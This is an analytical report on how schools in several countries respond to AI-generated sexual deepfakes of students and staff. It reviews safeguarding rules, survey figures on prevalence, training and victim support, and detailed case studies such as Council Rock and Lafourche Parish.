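The guidance calls for a safeguarding approach to every incident, whether or not the children consented, but its implications for punishment are less clear. In *KCSiE 2026*, a solicitor's summary for schools, Tarmey (2026) describes image-sharing as a safeguarding matter, not a disciplinary one, and wants the first response to be pastoral. May, in *KCSIE 2026*, a summary from a company that sells web-monitoring software to schools, says that sanctions may still be part of the response. May's reading is more convincing for fakes. Tarmey is mostly discussing pictures that pupils shared willingly, and punishing a girl for a photo of herself would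 deter others from asking for help. A boy who made a fake of her is in a different position, and a school can protect her first and discipline him later.

Schools still do not have to refer every case to the police under the guidance. They should respond proportionately, taking account of age, development and any coercion, so the response may be a police referral or a conversation in the safeguarding lead's office. According to May, safeguarding leads must record why they did or did not refer a case, clearly enough for another professional to follow their reasoning. A school in Issaquah's position could still wait under these rules, but it would have to record its reasons that day.

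All staff must now read the first part of the guidance in full. Before this year, staff who do not work directly with children could read a shorter version. A receptionist or cleaner may well be the first adult to hear pupils joking about a picture.

### Berlin and Guwahati, June 2026

Two pupils at a Berlin school allegedly spread AI-generated nudes of girls there. The school's leadership called the police, who were still investigating when ntv's *KI-Nacktbilder an Berliner Schule* (2026) reported the case on 25 June. In Issaquah, Lancaster and Almendralejo, parents had pressed for action. When a school calls the police, the girl's family does not have to start a criminal case against her classmate. The call may also preserve evidence, depending on how long staff waited after they first heard about the images.

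Social media posts alleged that a boy at St Francis de Sales School in Guwahati, north-east India, had made and shared explicit deepfakes of girls and teachers. The school said it learned of the allegations at about 12.30 p.m. on Thursday 11 June. *Guwahati's SFS School Launches Inquiry Into Alleged AI Deepfake Images Involving Students* (Lahkar, 2026) reported that by the time the school issued a press release on Friday, it had referred the matter to its Child Abuse Monitoring Committee, met parents and suspended the students directly involved until the inquiry ended. Another school in the city, Delhi Public School, had reportedly suspended a student for similar conduct. Nobody had independently verified the allegations.

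This was much faster than the response in Issaquah. The suspensions also separated the accused from the girls and teachers without waiting for a finding, though this somewhat harmed students who may turn out to have done nothing.

Lahkar's article mentions no report to the police, though the school may have made one and left it out of its press release. If it made none, that was a problem under Indian law. The Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act requires anyone who knows of an offence against a child, or fears that one is likely, to tell the police, and its definition of child pornography covers altered and computer-generated images. The school said it would take further action under school rules and the law after its inquiry, but the Act does not let a school finish an inquiry before reporting.

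The school also asked students and parents not to circulate images or unverified information, because doing so could cause distress and interfere with the investigation. A school can give this sound advice within a day, without knowing who is guilty. When two schools suspend students at about the same time, neither can easily tell whether the same pictures or the same group of friends connect the cases. English safeguarding leads have to consider at their first meeting whether to contact other schools, and the Korean education offices receive reports from all the schools in their area.

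### Speed, discretion and records

| | South Korea | Australia | England |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Police at once; education office within 48 hours | Official advice is to call the police first; legal duties vary by state | Safeguarding lead at once; police or social workers immediately if certain risks are present |
| Who decides whether the case leaves the school | The law, in nearly all cases | State procedure; in Victoria, staff must call the police | The safeguarding lead, with the head |
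| Who decides on punishment | A committee at the education office, except in minor cases | The school | The school |
| Where the record goes | Education office and, since 2024, the ministry's count; serious penalties go on the student's record | School and state files; eSafety counts only what people report to it | The school's own file, with reasons |

South Korea leaves schools the least choice, which protects girls when a head would rather keep an incident quiet. England's approach works better for the mildest cases. In another of the UK Council for Internet Safety's examples, an 11-year-old boy tells his teacher that a friend has sent him a naked selfie as a joke. The school speaks to both families, tells the friend to delete the photo and agrees a safety plan with the friend's parents. A police investigation of the friend would be hard to justify. The case for investigating a boy who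 makes fakes of classmates is much stronger, and English schools would be better served by a rule that they always refer those cases outside the school, even if they keep their discretion over pictures that children take of themselves.

How a ministry classifies these incidents in its national procedures also affects how staff see them. South Korea treats sexual deepfakes as school violence, Victoria's procedures treat them as student sexual offending, and England treats them as a child protection concern. Ireland's national anti-bullying procedures for schools, in place since September 2025, also cover sexual harassment. Children of the Digital Age's *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026) warns Irish schools not to handle every sexual deepfake solely as bullying, because it may also be a crime or a child protection matter. A teacher who consults only the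 bullying policy may not find the police contact details.

It is hard to tell how well schools follow these rules in any of the three countries. South Korea has figures for how many reports reached the ministry and how many went to the police, but the union's survey shows that some cases were not reported to the ministry. In Australia, the regulator believes that some schools do not call the police when they should. England asks schools for the most careful written reasons but does not collect them centrally, so each school may keep good records that nobody compares with those of other schools.

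A poll of teachers suggests how many such files there should be. Of the secondary teachers who answered a Teacher Tapp survey, 23 per cent knew of a pupil at their school who had used AI to make a sexual image or video of another pupil, and 19 per cent said it had been shared with classmates, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*. Among primary teachers, 3 per cent knew of such a case. These are shares of teachers, not schools, and several teachers may have had the same incident in mind. The poll did not establish whether those teachers told the safeguarding lead or whether the lead called anyone. Officials could find out by asking a sample of schools for anonymised logs and comparing the number of entries with what teachers in the same schools remember.

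## 2024 to 2026: what surveys and interviews found about schools' readiness

The English poll asked teachers only whether they knew of a case. American researchers have questioned students, parents and victims too, and asked what schools had prepared before a case arose. Their figures for how common the images are range from 2 to 40 per cent.

### How many students know of an image, and how many are in one

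The most widely quoted figures come from an online survey that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) ran between June and August 2024. CDT surveyed 1,316 high school students, along with 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents of students in grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18), and weighted the answers to match the national population. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) reported that 40 per cent of students and 29 per cent of teachers knew of a deepfake of someone connected with their school that had circulated in the previous school year.

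Those percentages cover deepfakes of every kind. CDT defined a deepfake as a realistic AI-made video, photo or recording of a person saying or doing something they had not done, so a harmless joke clip of the principal counted. Only 15 per cent of students and 11 per cent of teachers knew of a sexual one. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* wrongly reported that 40 per cent of students knew of an "explicit" deepfake, more than two and a half times the survey's figure. A year later EdCal's *Survey* (2025), an article for California school administrators, put the 40 per cent straight after a sentence about sexual images, which could lead readers to make the same mistake.

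CDT also multiplied the 15 per cent by the number of public high school students to estimate that 2.3 million had heard of such an image. The number of victims would be far smaller.

CDT repeated the survey between June and August 2025 with 1,030 students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) reported in *Hand in Hand* that 36 per cent of students and 27 per cent of teachers knew of a deepfake of any kind, and that 12 per cent of students and 8 per cent of teachers knew of a sexual one. A three-point fall in the figures for sexual deepfakes is close to what chance could produce in samples this size, so the problem may not have shrunk, but these answers are not evidence that it grew between the two school years. Among parents, the figure for sexual deepfakes rose from 7 to 10 per cent.

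The follow-up also found that 14 per cent of teachers who used AI for many school purposes had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, compared with 4 per cent of those who used it for few or none. This is weak evidence that AI in lessons leads to such images, since schools do not provide nudify apps. Teachers who use AI a lot may be quicker to recognise a deepfake.

Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 between 27 September and 7 October 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). It defined deepfake nudes as realistic nude photos or videos of a real person made with technology. Thirteen per cent of respondents said they personally knew someone else who had been a target while under 18. A target was a person who had had such an image made of them by someone else, or who had found out that others were sharing one. Among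 the 13- to 17-year-olds, 6 per cent said they had been victims themselves.

Melissa Stroebel, Thorn's head of research, said the 6 per cent figure meant at least one victim in every classroom (Banerji, 2025, *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets*). That works as an average, but cases cluster, so one boy may make pictures of half the girls in his class while another school has no cases. The 6 per cent also represents about 43 teenagers.

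Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) has the newest direct measure of minors' experiences with deepfake nudes. Thorn surveyed 1,003 minors between 12 November and 1 December 2025 and asked the 657 aged 13 to 17 about deepfake nudes. Four per cent said that, to the best of their knowledge, somebody had made one of them. Seven per cent said they had seen one of another child, and 13 per cent weren't sure whether they had. Two per cent said they had made one of someone else.

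In the survey, 5 per cent of the boys and 2 per cent of the girls said they had been depicted. This fits badly with the known cases and with CDT's 2024 survey, in which 51 per cent of students who knew of a sexual deepfake had heard of more cases involving girls than boys, and 14 per cent had heard of more involving boys. The 4 per cent overall is only about 26 people, so a few different answers could reverse the order. Girls may also be less likely to know they have been depicted, as some of the Lancaster victims learned of their pictures a year after the first tip.

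The two Thorn figures, 6 and 4 per cent, do not establish a decline either, because the samples differed and Thorn warns that surveys on this subject are hard to compare. Both figures may be too low, since minors needed a parent's consent to take part and teenagers who are ashamed of what happened may not report it. Joke answers could also make the figures too high. When the true figure is a few per cent, a small number of teenagers who falsely answer yes for fun can inflate the estimate badly, although Thorn screened the later survey for bots and careless answers.

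### Why the figures disagree

The surveys look inconsistent mainly because they asked about different things.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laird and colleagues, summer 2024 | High school students | Knew of any deepfake of someone connected with their school | 40% |
| Laird and colleagues, summer 2024 | High school students | Knew of a sexual one | 15% |
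| Laird and colleagues, summer 2025 | High school students | Knew of a sexual one | 12% |
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | Ages 13 to 20 | Personally knew someone targeted while under 18 | 13% |
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | Ages 13 to 17 | Had been depicted | 6% |
| Thorn, late 2025 | Ages 13 to 17 | Had been depicted | 4% |
| Thorn, late 2025 | Ages 13 to 17 | Had made one of someone else | 2% |

A survey can find that far more students know of a fake sexual image than appear in one, because many people can know of the same case. Beverly Vista Middle School had about 750 students and 16 known victims. After the district wrote to parents, staff and older students, most of the school must have known. A survey there that spring could have correctly found that nearly everyone knew of a fake sexual image and that 2 per cent of students appeared in one.

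In a 2023 Thorn survey, 11 per cent of minors thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and another 10 per cent preferred not to say. Far fewer, 2 per cent, admitted in 2025 to making one. Many classmates can know about the same boy, and some makers will lie to a survey. Thorn adds that teenagers may misjudge how often their peers do this.

Surveys of principals avoid some of this, because each school counts once. According to the website Vucense, the RAND Corporation found that 13 per cent of US principals reported bullying involving deepfakes in the school years 2023–24 and 2024–25. The figure was 22 per cent in high schools and 20 per cent in middle schools. But this question also covered all deepfakes, not only sexual ones, and principals can report only the incidents they learn of. In CDT's 2024 survey, only 34 per cent of students thought their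 school was good at catching those who share sexual deepfakes.

The surveys' wording does not fully explain the gap between what teenagers and schools report. If 4 per cent of teenagers have been depicted, a high school of 1,000 would have about 40 victims on average, yet only about one high school in five knows of a case. Schools probably miss most cases, and many of the teenagers probably had in mind something other than a classmate's fake, such as a picture made by a stranger online. Even fewer cases appear in the news, and Pfefferkorn calls their number "minuscule" for a country with more than 54 million schoolchildren.

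### Teachers as targets

In CDT's 2024 survey, 43 per cent of the teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school said that one showed a member of staff, and 58 per cent said that one showed a student. The first figure probably overstates how often staff are the targets, since teachers are more likely to hear about a colleague than about a student, and 79 per cent of the students who knew of such an image said it showed a student. Still, 43 per cent is a large share for a group that most school guidance leaves out. 404 Media reports that a student in Texas was accused of making sexual deepfakes of a teacher and sharing them online. In Maryland, police arrested a teacher after a fake recording appeared to capture the principal of the same school making racist remarks. In August 2026 Banerji described students' fakes of educators as part of the same growing problem as fakes of classmates.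 When the target is a teacher, the duty to report child abuse and the laws on AI CSAM will not normally apply, because she is an adult. She may have to go on teaching and marking the student who made the picture, and she may be slow to complain because the head who investigates is also her employer. Laird and colleagues, who point out that 77 per cent of teachers are women, want school policies, training and support to cover staff as well as students.

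### Policies and training

In the 2024 survey, 60 per cent of teachers either said their school or district had not shared a policy with them on sexual images spread without consent, whether real or fake, or were unsure whether it had. Some of their schools may have had a policy, but teachers who don't know about it can't use it when a student comes to them for help.

The 2025 survey asked only about fakes. Twenty-one per cent of teachers said their school had shared a policy with them, 69 per cent said it had not, and 10 per cent weren't sure. In 2024, 54 per cent of teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school had received a policy on such images, as had 25 per cent of the others, which works out at about 28 per cent of all teachers. The share therefore seems to have fallen slightly. The 60 per cent isn't comparable with the 2025 figure, because a school may have a policy on real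 nudes and none on fakes.

CDT also asked what teachers' training had covered:

| Topic | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to protect the privacy of the student depicted | 16% | 9% |
| How the discipline policy applies to students who share fakes | 16% | 10% |
| Whom to tell in the school or district | 13% | 10% |
| How to communicate with the families involved | 9% | 9% |

A classroom teacher can leave the families and the discipline policy to someone else but needs to know whom to tell about an incident, and nine in ten teachers had not learned that in training. English schools give frontline staff a one-page summary that tells them, which would cost an American district almost nothing to copy. CDT has also written a model policy for districts, as EdCal reported in September 2025.

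Laird and colleagues think the difference between 54 and 25 per cent suggests that schools write policies only after an incident. That is likely, though there would be a similar difference if teachers who had received a policy were better at noticing incidents. The Stanford interviews support the first explanation, at least for lessons to students. Several interviewees said schools often teach about online exploitation only after an incident.

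Teachers were worried about deepfakes well before most of them had any guidance. In September 2024 the EdWeek Research Center, Education Week's polling arm, ran a nationally representative survey of more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders (Education Week, 2024). More than half were somewhat or very concerned that students would make deepfakes of their peers or of educators. Sixty-seven per cent believed a deepfake had misled their students, but that figure could include fake videos of politicians. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026), published on 4 November 2026, reports the centre's newest data. Many educators are still not well informed about the risk, three years after the cases in Issaquah and Westfield.

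### What schools offer victims

In the 2024 survey, only 10 per cent of students said their school had provided resources to help victims of AI-generated sexual images report to the police. The figures for help with getting the images taken down and with getting counselling were also 10 per cent each. Schools probably provide more help than this, because students who have never needed it may not know what exists. But teachers, who should know more, gave lower figures of 8 per cent for help with reporting to the police and 5 per cent for help with removal. Only 37 per cent of students, and 29 per cent of LGBTQ+ students, thought their school had an effective way to help victims.

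Punishment was much more common. Of the teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school, 71 per cent said the school had expelled a student who shared one, suspended a student for more than three days or gone to the police.

The 2025 survey found clear improvement only in help for victims. The share of teachers whose school had provided any resources for people depicted in fakes rose from 17 to 27 per cent. The shares whose school had helped with removing images, reporting to the police and reporting to the school each rose from between 5 and 12 per cent to between 15 and 17 per cent. The figures for punishment cannot show a trend because only 37 teachers in the 2025 survey knew of a student who had shared a sexual deepfake.

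The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, runs a free service called Take It Down that helps remove sexual images of people under 18 from online platforms. A student can use it anonymously and doesn't have to send anyone the picture. It works only on public or unencrypted platforms that have agreed to take part, so it may not reach a private chat. To offer this help, a school needs only to tell the student that the service exists.

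Banerji reports that in Thorn's 2024 survey, 16 per cent of those targeted did not look for support because they feared shame, blamed themselves or thought nobody would believe them. More than half of those who did went to a parent, teacher or other adult. Wilmoth (2025), in guidance for RAINN, the largest American organisation against sexual violence, warns that schools often harm victims further by failing to report the abuse or by compromising their privacy during the investigation. If Francesca Mani's account is right, Westfield compromised girls' privacy by calling them to the office over the school intercom. Only 9 per cent of teachers in 2025 said that their training had covered privacy in these cases.

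### Crisis plans and late reports

Surveys can find out whether a school has a policy, but they are poor at showing what staff do on the day. Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues Shelby Grossman and Sunny Liu looked at this through 52 interviews between June 2024 and February 2025. They spoke to:

- nine employees of non-governmental organisations
- eight staff of online platforms and eight groups that train schools online
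- seven academics
- six current or former law enforcement officers
- four state legislators or their aides
- three staff of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and two US government employees
- two victims, a victim's parent and a victim's lawyer
- one teacher.

The study included one teacher and no school leaders, so it has only outsiders' accounts of most decisions schools made. A principal might have explained a delay that looked like indifference to police. Records from districts in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington partly fill this gap, but only for cases already in the news.

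Within those limits, the findings are consistent. Teachers generally lacked training in handling a case, and schools tended to have no crisis management plan for one. Some schools were slow to act on a tip or reported late to the authorities. Pfefferkorn gives poor knowledge of state law as one possible reason, which a clearer law like Pennsylvania's does not fix if staff haven't heard of it.

A plan would have helped in Issaquah, where administrators disagreed over how to interview students. Even a short plan could name who calls the police, who calls the families, and who takes over if either of those people appears in an image.

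How often schools mishandle these incidents is much less certain. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a summary of the study, refers to missteps at "some schools" that had an incident. Pfefferkorn told Stanford HAI in an interview that schools' responses "often make it worse for the victims". The evidence supports "some schools" better than "often". But the survey and interview findings on training agree, and they are unlikely to share the same error because the survey used a national sample and the interviews were with people close to the cases.

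### Whether to warn students

The Stanford interviews suggest that most schools do not talk to students about nudify apps. Pfefferkorn says it is debatable whether they should, because a warning might lead some students to try an app they had never heard of.

It is reasonable to fear that warning students about deepfake nudes could give some of them the idea of making them. In autumn 2024, only 31 per cent of the teenagers in Thorn's survey had heard the term "deepfake nudes", and 59 per cent said they had not. A school assembly could have introduced several hundred children to the idea at once, and just one of them could make pictures of a whole class.

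But the apps' own publicity already reaches young people. Among the few in that survey who had made deepfake nudes of others, 71 per cent had found the technology through social media and 53 per cent through a search engine, according to Banerji. The group was only about two dozen people, so the percentages are rough, but nothing suggests that they needed a teacher to tell them about it. Awareness has probably grown since 2024. Schools' silence also harms the girls. In Almendralejo, some of them hid what had happened because they feared blame.

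Sameer Hinduja, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, told the AP in a report published by PBS that he wants schools to update their deepfake policies and explain them better, so that students do not think staff are "completely oblivious". Kristin Woelfel of CDT suggested that schools teach what a deepfake is, what harm it does, what the consequences are and whom to tell, as Langreo reported in *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit 'Deepfakes.' Are Schools Prepared?* (2024). Anjali Verma, then president of the National Student Council, wanted age-appropriate lessons on this to begin in elementary school. In CDT's 2025 survey, 65 per cent of students and 76 per cent of parents thought that schoolwide discussions of the harm to victims would be effective in preventing students from sharing such images. These figures show only what people thought would work, and the same students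 had more confidence in criminal penalties and expulsion.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because little of what Woelfel wants taught would help anyone make a picture. A teacher can say that faking a sexual image of a real person is abuse and may be a crime, and tell students which member of staff to go to, without mentioning any app or how it works. Telling students whom to go to carries hardly any risk, yet only 11 per cent of students in 2025 said their school had done so, down from 15 per cent the year before. Forty per cent had received any discussion or guidance at all. The argument for silence no longer applies once a case has broken out, since the students already know, and it never justified leaving staff untrained.

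No study seems to have measured whether such lessons lead to more images or fewer. A district could find out by introducing them in half its schools a year before the rest. It would need to ask students anonymously, before and after the lessons, whether anyone had made such a picture of them, because a rise in reports could mean either that more boys had tried an app or that more girls knew whom to tell.

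## 2025: evidence lost and found in Council Rock and Lafourche Parish

Even a school with a plan and trained staff will find it difficult to establish what happened when students have shared the pictures in disappearing messages. In two American cases from 2025, police recovered images using legal powers that schools do not have. In Council Rock, Pennsylvania, parents say the school waited five days before calling the police. In Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, a sheriff's deputy who already worked in the school began looking on the first morning but found nothing that day.

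### Council Rock: five days in March

Most public information about the Council Rock case comes from parents of the girls. The parents spoke anonymously to The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates*. The district declined to comment on the dates and said privacy law limited what it could share.

According to the parents, boys at Newtown Middle School told the principal about the images on Friday 14 March 2025. The principal met the accused boy and his father. On Monday one of the girls told her mother, who had heard nothing from the school. The mother says that when she phoned the principal, the principal had a list of parents to call but had not got to it yet. Police later told parents that the school had contacted them five days after the boys' report, which would be Wednesday 19 March.

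A district spokesperson said that the police investigation "began promptly upon the district's notification". This doesn't contradict the parents' account, because it doesn't say when the notification came. The delay probably didn't break any reporting rule, since the Lancaster district attorney had concluded three months earlier that school staff in Pennsylvania did not have to report fakes made by minors.

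It could still have led to the loss of evidence. As in Issaquah, the accused boy apparently learned of the school's inquiry before the police did, and could have deleted pictures. The parents believe there were more pictures and videos than police saw, partly because of what other students told their daughters. Rumours about such pictures tend to grow, so this is weak evidence that anything is missing, but after five days nobody can rule it out.

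The police obtained images from Snapchat. The parents say there were 11 victims, and that Snapchat's data also led police to a second boy. The local paper's first report on the investigation, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Council Rock middle schooler investigated over alleged deepfake images of girls* (2025), described allegations against one student. If police had relied on a confession from him, they might never have identified the second boy.

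The parents call the demand to Snapchat a subpoena. US police can use a subpoena to get account details, such as a name and phone number, but they generally need a search warrant for the contents of messages, so they may have used a warrant here.

*Student Charged After Allegedly Using AI For Making Inappropriate Images* (2025), a local news article, reports that word of the images spread around the school in spring and that the investigation became public in early June. *Council Rock School Board Addresses AI-Image Case* (2025) reports that the school board president discussed the case publicly that summer, but the parents say the district never sent families a message about it. They also say school leaders warned their daughters against spreading rumours. Such a warning can protect a boy who has not been found responsible, but it can also silence students who know which pictures exist when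 investigators need to hear from them.

Newtown Township police charged both boys with unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor. Judging by its name, this is one of Pennsylvania's lighter offences for young people, not one of the felonies that the Lancaster boys faced. The parents say the juvenile court adjudicated both boys delinquent. By then the boys and the girls were attending the same high school. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, who represents four of the parents and also represented Lancaster families, says the district moved the boys to other schools only after the court had finished and formal demand letters had been sent.

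The district may have thought it unfair to move a boy before a court had ruled. That is a good argument against expelling him, but a weaker one against temporarily changing his timetable or building. The police already had the images, and the girls shared corridors with the boys in the meantime.

### Lafourche Parish, 26 August 2025

The girls at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, went to an adult almost immediately. Hollingsworth and Brook reconstructed the day for the AP, mostly from a recording of a school disciplinary hearing.

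At about 7 a.m. a 13-year-old girl went to the guidance counsellor with two friends, one of them close to tears. She had come to support them and did not yet know that there were images of her too. None of the girls had seen the images, but boys at school had told them about them. The girls accused a classmate and two students from other schools of making the images and spreading them on Snapchat and possibly TikTok.

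The deputy assigned to the school took up the case. She wrote in her first report, quoted in WBRZ's *Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office shares update on investigation into AI nude images* (2025), that several girls described a TikTok video with their faces on nude bodies. She searched social media and found nothing. Staff interviewed several students, and none took responsibility. The girl's father spoke to the counsellor that morning and came away thinking it was "just hearsay and rumors".

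More girls came forward during the day, and the teasing continued. In the afternoon the 13-year-old returned to the counsellor and asked to phone her father. She says staff refused. One of her lawyers later told the school board that staff had answered, "We don't need to get parents involved right now," according to Louisiana Radio Network. The school district and the sheriff say the school contacted parents during the day. Both accounts can be true, because her father had already spoken to the counsellor in the morning. She texted her father "Dad" and wrote to her sister, "It's not getting handled."

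At 2 p.m. the principal checked again and heard that there were still no pictures. She doubted that any existed. At the hearing, she answered "Kids lie a lot" when the girl's lawyer asked why the deputy had not checked the accused boy's phone and why the boy had been allowed on the same bus as the girl.

About 15 minutes after that check, the girl got on the bus and saw the boy showing the images to a friend. A photo taken on the bus supports her account. Superintendent Jarod Martin later told the school board that bus video showed at least half a dozen students circulating the images.

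The principal seems to have given the failed search too much weight. The deputy looked through public posts, where private Snapchat messages don't appear, so the search would have turned up nothing whether the girls were right or wrong. Some doubt was reasonable, because a false rumour can also reach many girls in a morning. Testing the rumour meant finding a boy who had seen a picture, and the girls had heard about the images from boys.

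In the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (2025), Sheriff Craig Webre and Martin defended the decision to stop for the day, writing that nothing had pointed to physical violence and that officials had no reason to delay dismissal. But the school could have asked a parent to collect one of the two students, or put one of them on another bus, without delaying everyone's dismissal. Neither step would have required proof that the images existed.

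### How the images came to light

On the bus the girl slapped the boy, who shrugged it off. She hit him again and asked why she was the only one doing this. Two classmates then hit him, and she climbed over a seat and punched and stomped on him, according to the principal. Another student's recording of the fight reached Facebook, where most commenters wanted the school to punish the attackers.

This video led officers to take statements and get search warrants for phones and social media accounts. They found AI-generated nudes of eight girls at the school and two adults. Some coverage got this figure wrong. *Sheriff*, a report by the radio company Audacy, described eight images of the 13-year-old alone.

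The deputy had been in the building since the morning, so the school had involved police early, which the Issaquah and Lancaster schools are blamed for not doing. But early police involvement is of little use if the officer looks only at what is publicly visible. A judge might have refused a warrant at noon, though, when the girls could only report what boys had told them. After the fight, officers could also draw on what witnesses had seen on the bus.

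Once Lafourche Parish detectives had warrants, they moved quickly. They charged the first boy on 15 September, 20 days after the girls' report, according to the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025). In Lancaster, nine months passed between the tip and the seizure of a phone.

### Expelling the girl

The disciplinary hearing took place on the day detectives charged the boy. The panel expelled the girl, and the district assigned her to an alternative school for a planned full semester of 89 school days. The principal would not tell the girl's lawyers what discipline the boy faced, and the district cited student privacy law. In CBS News' *Louisiana dad speaks out after students allegedly shared "extremely explicit" deepfake*, the family's attorney said the boy had moved to another school without being suspended or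 expelled.

There is a case for punishing the girl. She hit a boy who was not fighting back, drew in two other students, and kept going after they joined her. A school cannot let students settle complaints with their fists, and a boy accused of something terrible is still entitled to ride home safely. Martin was right when he told the board that "in life we can be both victims and perpetrators".

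The length of the punishment is much harder to defend. She had reported the images at 7 a.m., gone back for help and asked for her father, and her lawyers say she also told a teacher, according to KPEL, a Louisiana radio station. The school then put her on a bus with the boy. Whether or not the district disciplined him, it kept her away from her classmates for about half a school year over a fight that adults might have prevented by acting sooner. A short suspension would have marked the violence as wrong and been less likely to make other girls think that reporting ends badly for them.

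Schools find it easier to punish students for fighting than for AI-generated images, because they usually have better proof of the fight. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, told the AP that when adults ignore digital harm, "the only moment that becomes visible is when the victim finally breaks." But at Sixth Ward the boys' conduct was visible too, because the bus video showed students passing the images around.

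Title IX formally gave the girl some protection. Under the federal rules in force in 2025, once any school employee learned of alleged sexual harassment, the school had to promptly offer the victim supportive measures, such as a changed schedule or a ban on contact. The rules also barred a school from using misconduct charges over the same events to interfere with a student's rights. This rule would not excuse a real assault, so her lawyers would have to show that the district meant to interfere with her rights, or else rely on how it handled her report that day.

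At the alternative school she began skipping meals and did none of the online work for several days, and her father found her therapy for depression and anxiety. He says nobody noticed at first that she had stopped working. By the time of her appeal, seven weeks after the first hearing, she could have returned on probation, but the district wanted her to stay another 12 weeks because of the assignments she had missed since being expelled.

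On 5 November the school board let her return at once. One member, Henry Lafont, said he disliked much of what the video showed but was trying to consider what she had been through that day. She went back on 7 November, on probation until 29 January 2026, which barred her from dances, sports and clubs. The board kept the expulsion on her record, according to KPEL, so the vote was only a partial reversal, though many accounts treat it as a full one.

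### The district's reply and what has happened since

Martin said that the district had followed all its protocols for reporting misconduct, and that the public had heard a "one-sided story" that did not capture all of a complex case. He may be right on both points. Privacy law keeps the district from answering in detail, and much of the public account comes from the girl's family and lawyers. But protocols help only if they are designed for this kind of case. The district was just starting to develop AI policies, its guidance to schools was mainly about academic work, and its cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018, before nudify apps were widely available.

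In November, Webre warned publicly that school and district officials had received threats. In December, detectives charged a second boy with ten counts of unlawful dissemination of AI-created images, the same charges as the first boy. The number of counts matches the number of people depicted. KPEL reports that the offence carries at most six months in jail, so the charge is much lighter than one under the Louisiana law with the five-year minimum. No outcome for either boy appears to be public. The girl's family said they would sue the district in federal court, partly to have the expulsion removed from her record, but there is no sign yet that they have.

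The case also prompted legislation. The family welcomed two bills that were before the legislature in March 2026, but their lawyer, Gregory Miller, wanted the software companies held liable too (Curtis, 2026, *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images*). Both bills became law, and a third law deals with schools directly. All three took effect on 1 August 2026.

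The first, *SB42* (Louisiana Legislature, 2026), prohibits using AI to create child sexual abuse material. The House had added a right for depicted minors to sue, but the final version dropped it (Louisiana Legislature, *Conference Committee Report Digest SB 42*, 2026). The second makes it illegal to use a child's image to generate such material with AI, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's Office.

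The third law bars students and staff from using a deepfake against a school student with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, or from maliciously spreading or selling one. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest ACT 496 (SB 346)* (2026), it also lets the state education board write rules to carry out the ban. The law itself seems to leave it to those rules to set how a school responds on the day of a report. The ban would not protect teachers, although two of the ten people depicted in Lafourche were adults.

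### Where the proof is, and how long it lasts

Neither school needed a copy of an image to act. A school can discipline a student based on credible witness accounts, and it can separate students with less evidence. But proof matters when a boy denies everything, his family contests a punishment, or prosecutors have to decide on charges. Proof can come from at least six sources, which differ greatly in who can access them and how quickly the material disappears.

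| Source | Who can get it | How long it usually lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Witness accounts | School staff and police, by asking | Students may compare stories within hours |
| The suspect's phone | Police with a warrant or consent; school staff in limited circumstances | Until someone deletes the material; many phones keep deleted photos for about a month |
| Cloud and app accounts | The account holder; police with a warrant | Until the holder or the operator deletes the material |
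| Platform records | Police, through a subpoena or warrant | Often gone once the recipients have opened a message, unless somebody saved it |
| Payment records | The cardholder; police, usually with a subpoena | Often years |
| Bus video | The school or its bus contractor | Often days or weeks, before the system records over it |

Witness accounts are the only evidence that a principal can always collect on the first day. A student who has seen a picture can describe it, name the person who showed it and remember the account that sent it, without staff having to look at anything. But much of what students say is second-hand, and the best witnesses may have received or forwarded the image themselves. If staff open an interview by asking who made the picture, they will probably get silence. Asking each student separately what they saw and where, before the students can talk to one another,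 is more useful. The boys who went to the Council Rock principal were especially valuable witnesses because they came forward without being asked.

The suspect's phone may hold the images, the source photos, related messages and traces of the app, but the suspect also has the most reason to destroy this evidence. Finding nothing on a phone therefore proves little. In Radnor, another Pennsylvania district, police told parents that a boy's phone no longer held the app he had used or the videos he admitted making. Finding an image on a phone shows that the owner had it but doesn't prove that he made it.

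**Cloud and app accounts** can hold copies the account owner has forgotten, because many phones back up photos automatically. The app that made the image may also have kept a copy, but its operator may be in a country where an American warrant has no force, and may keep few records.

Platform records established the number of suspects in Council Rock. Snapchat's servers normally delete a picture once every recipient has opened it, and delete unopened ones after about a month at most, so police who recover images from the servers often depend on somebody having saved them. The company's account data can also help link a username to a real person, even if no picture survives.

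American police can ask a platform to preserve its existing data for 90 days, and can renew the request once. They need a judge's approval only to get the contents later. Preservation requests are the best practical argument for calling the police on the first day, because an officer who is still unsure whether the girls are right can keep the records from being deleted. A request on 19 March could save only what was still on Snapchat's servers that day.

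**Payment records** exist only if somebody paid for the app, and some apps offer a few images free. A card statement can show the date of a purchase, but not whose photo was uploaded or which member of the household used the app. Nothing public suggests that police relied on such records in either case.

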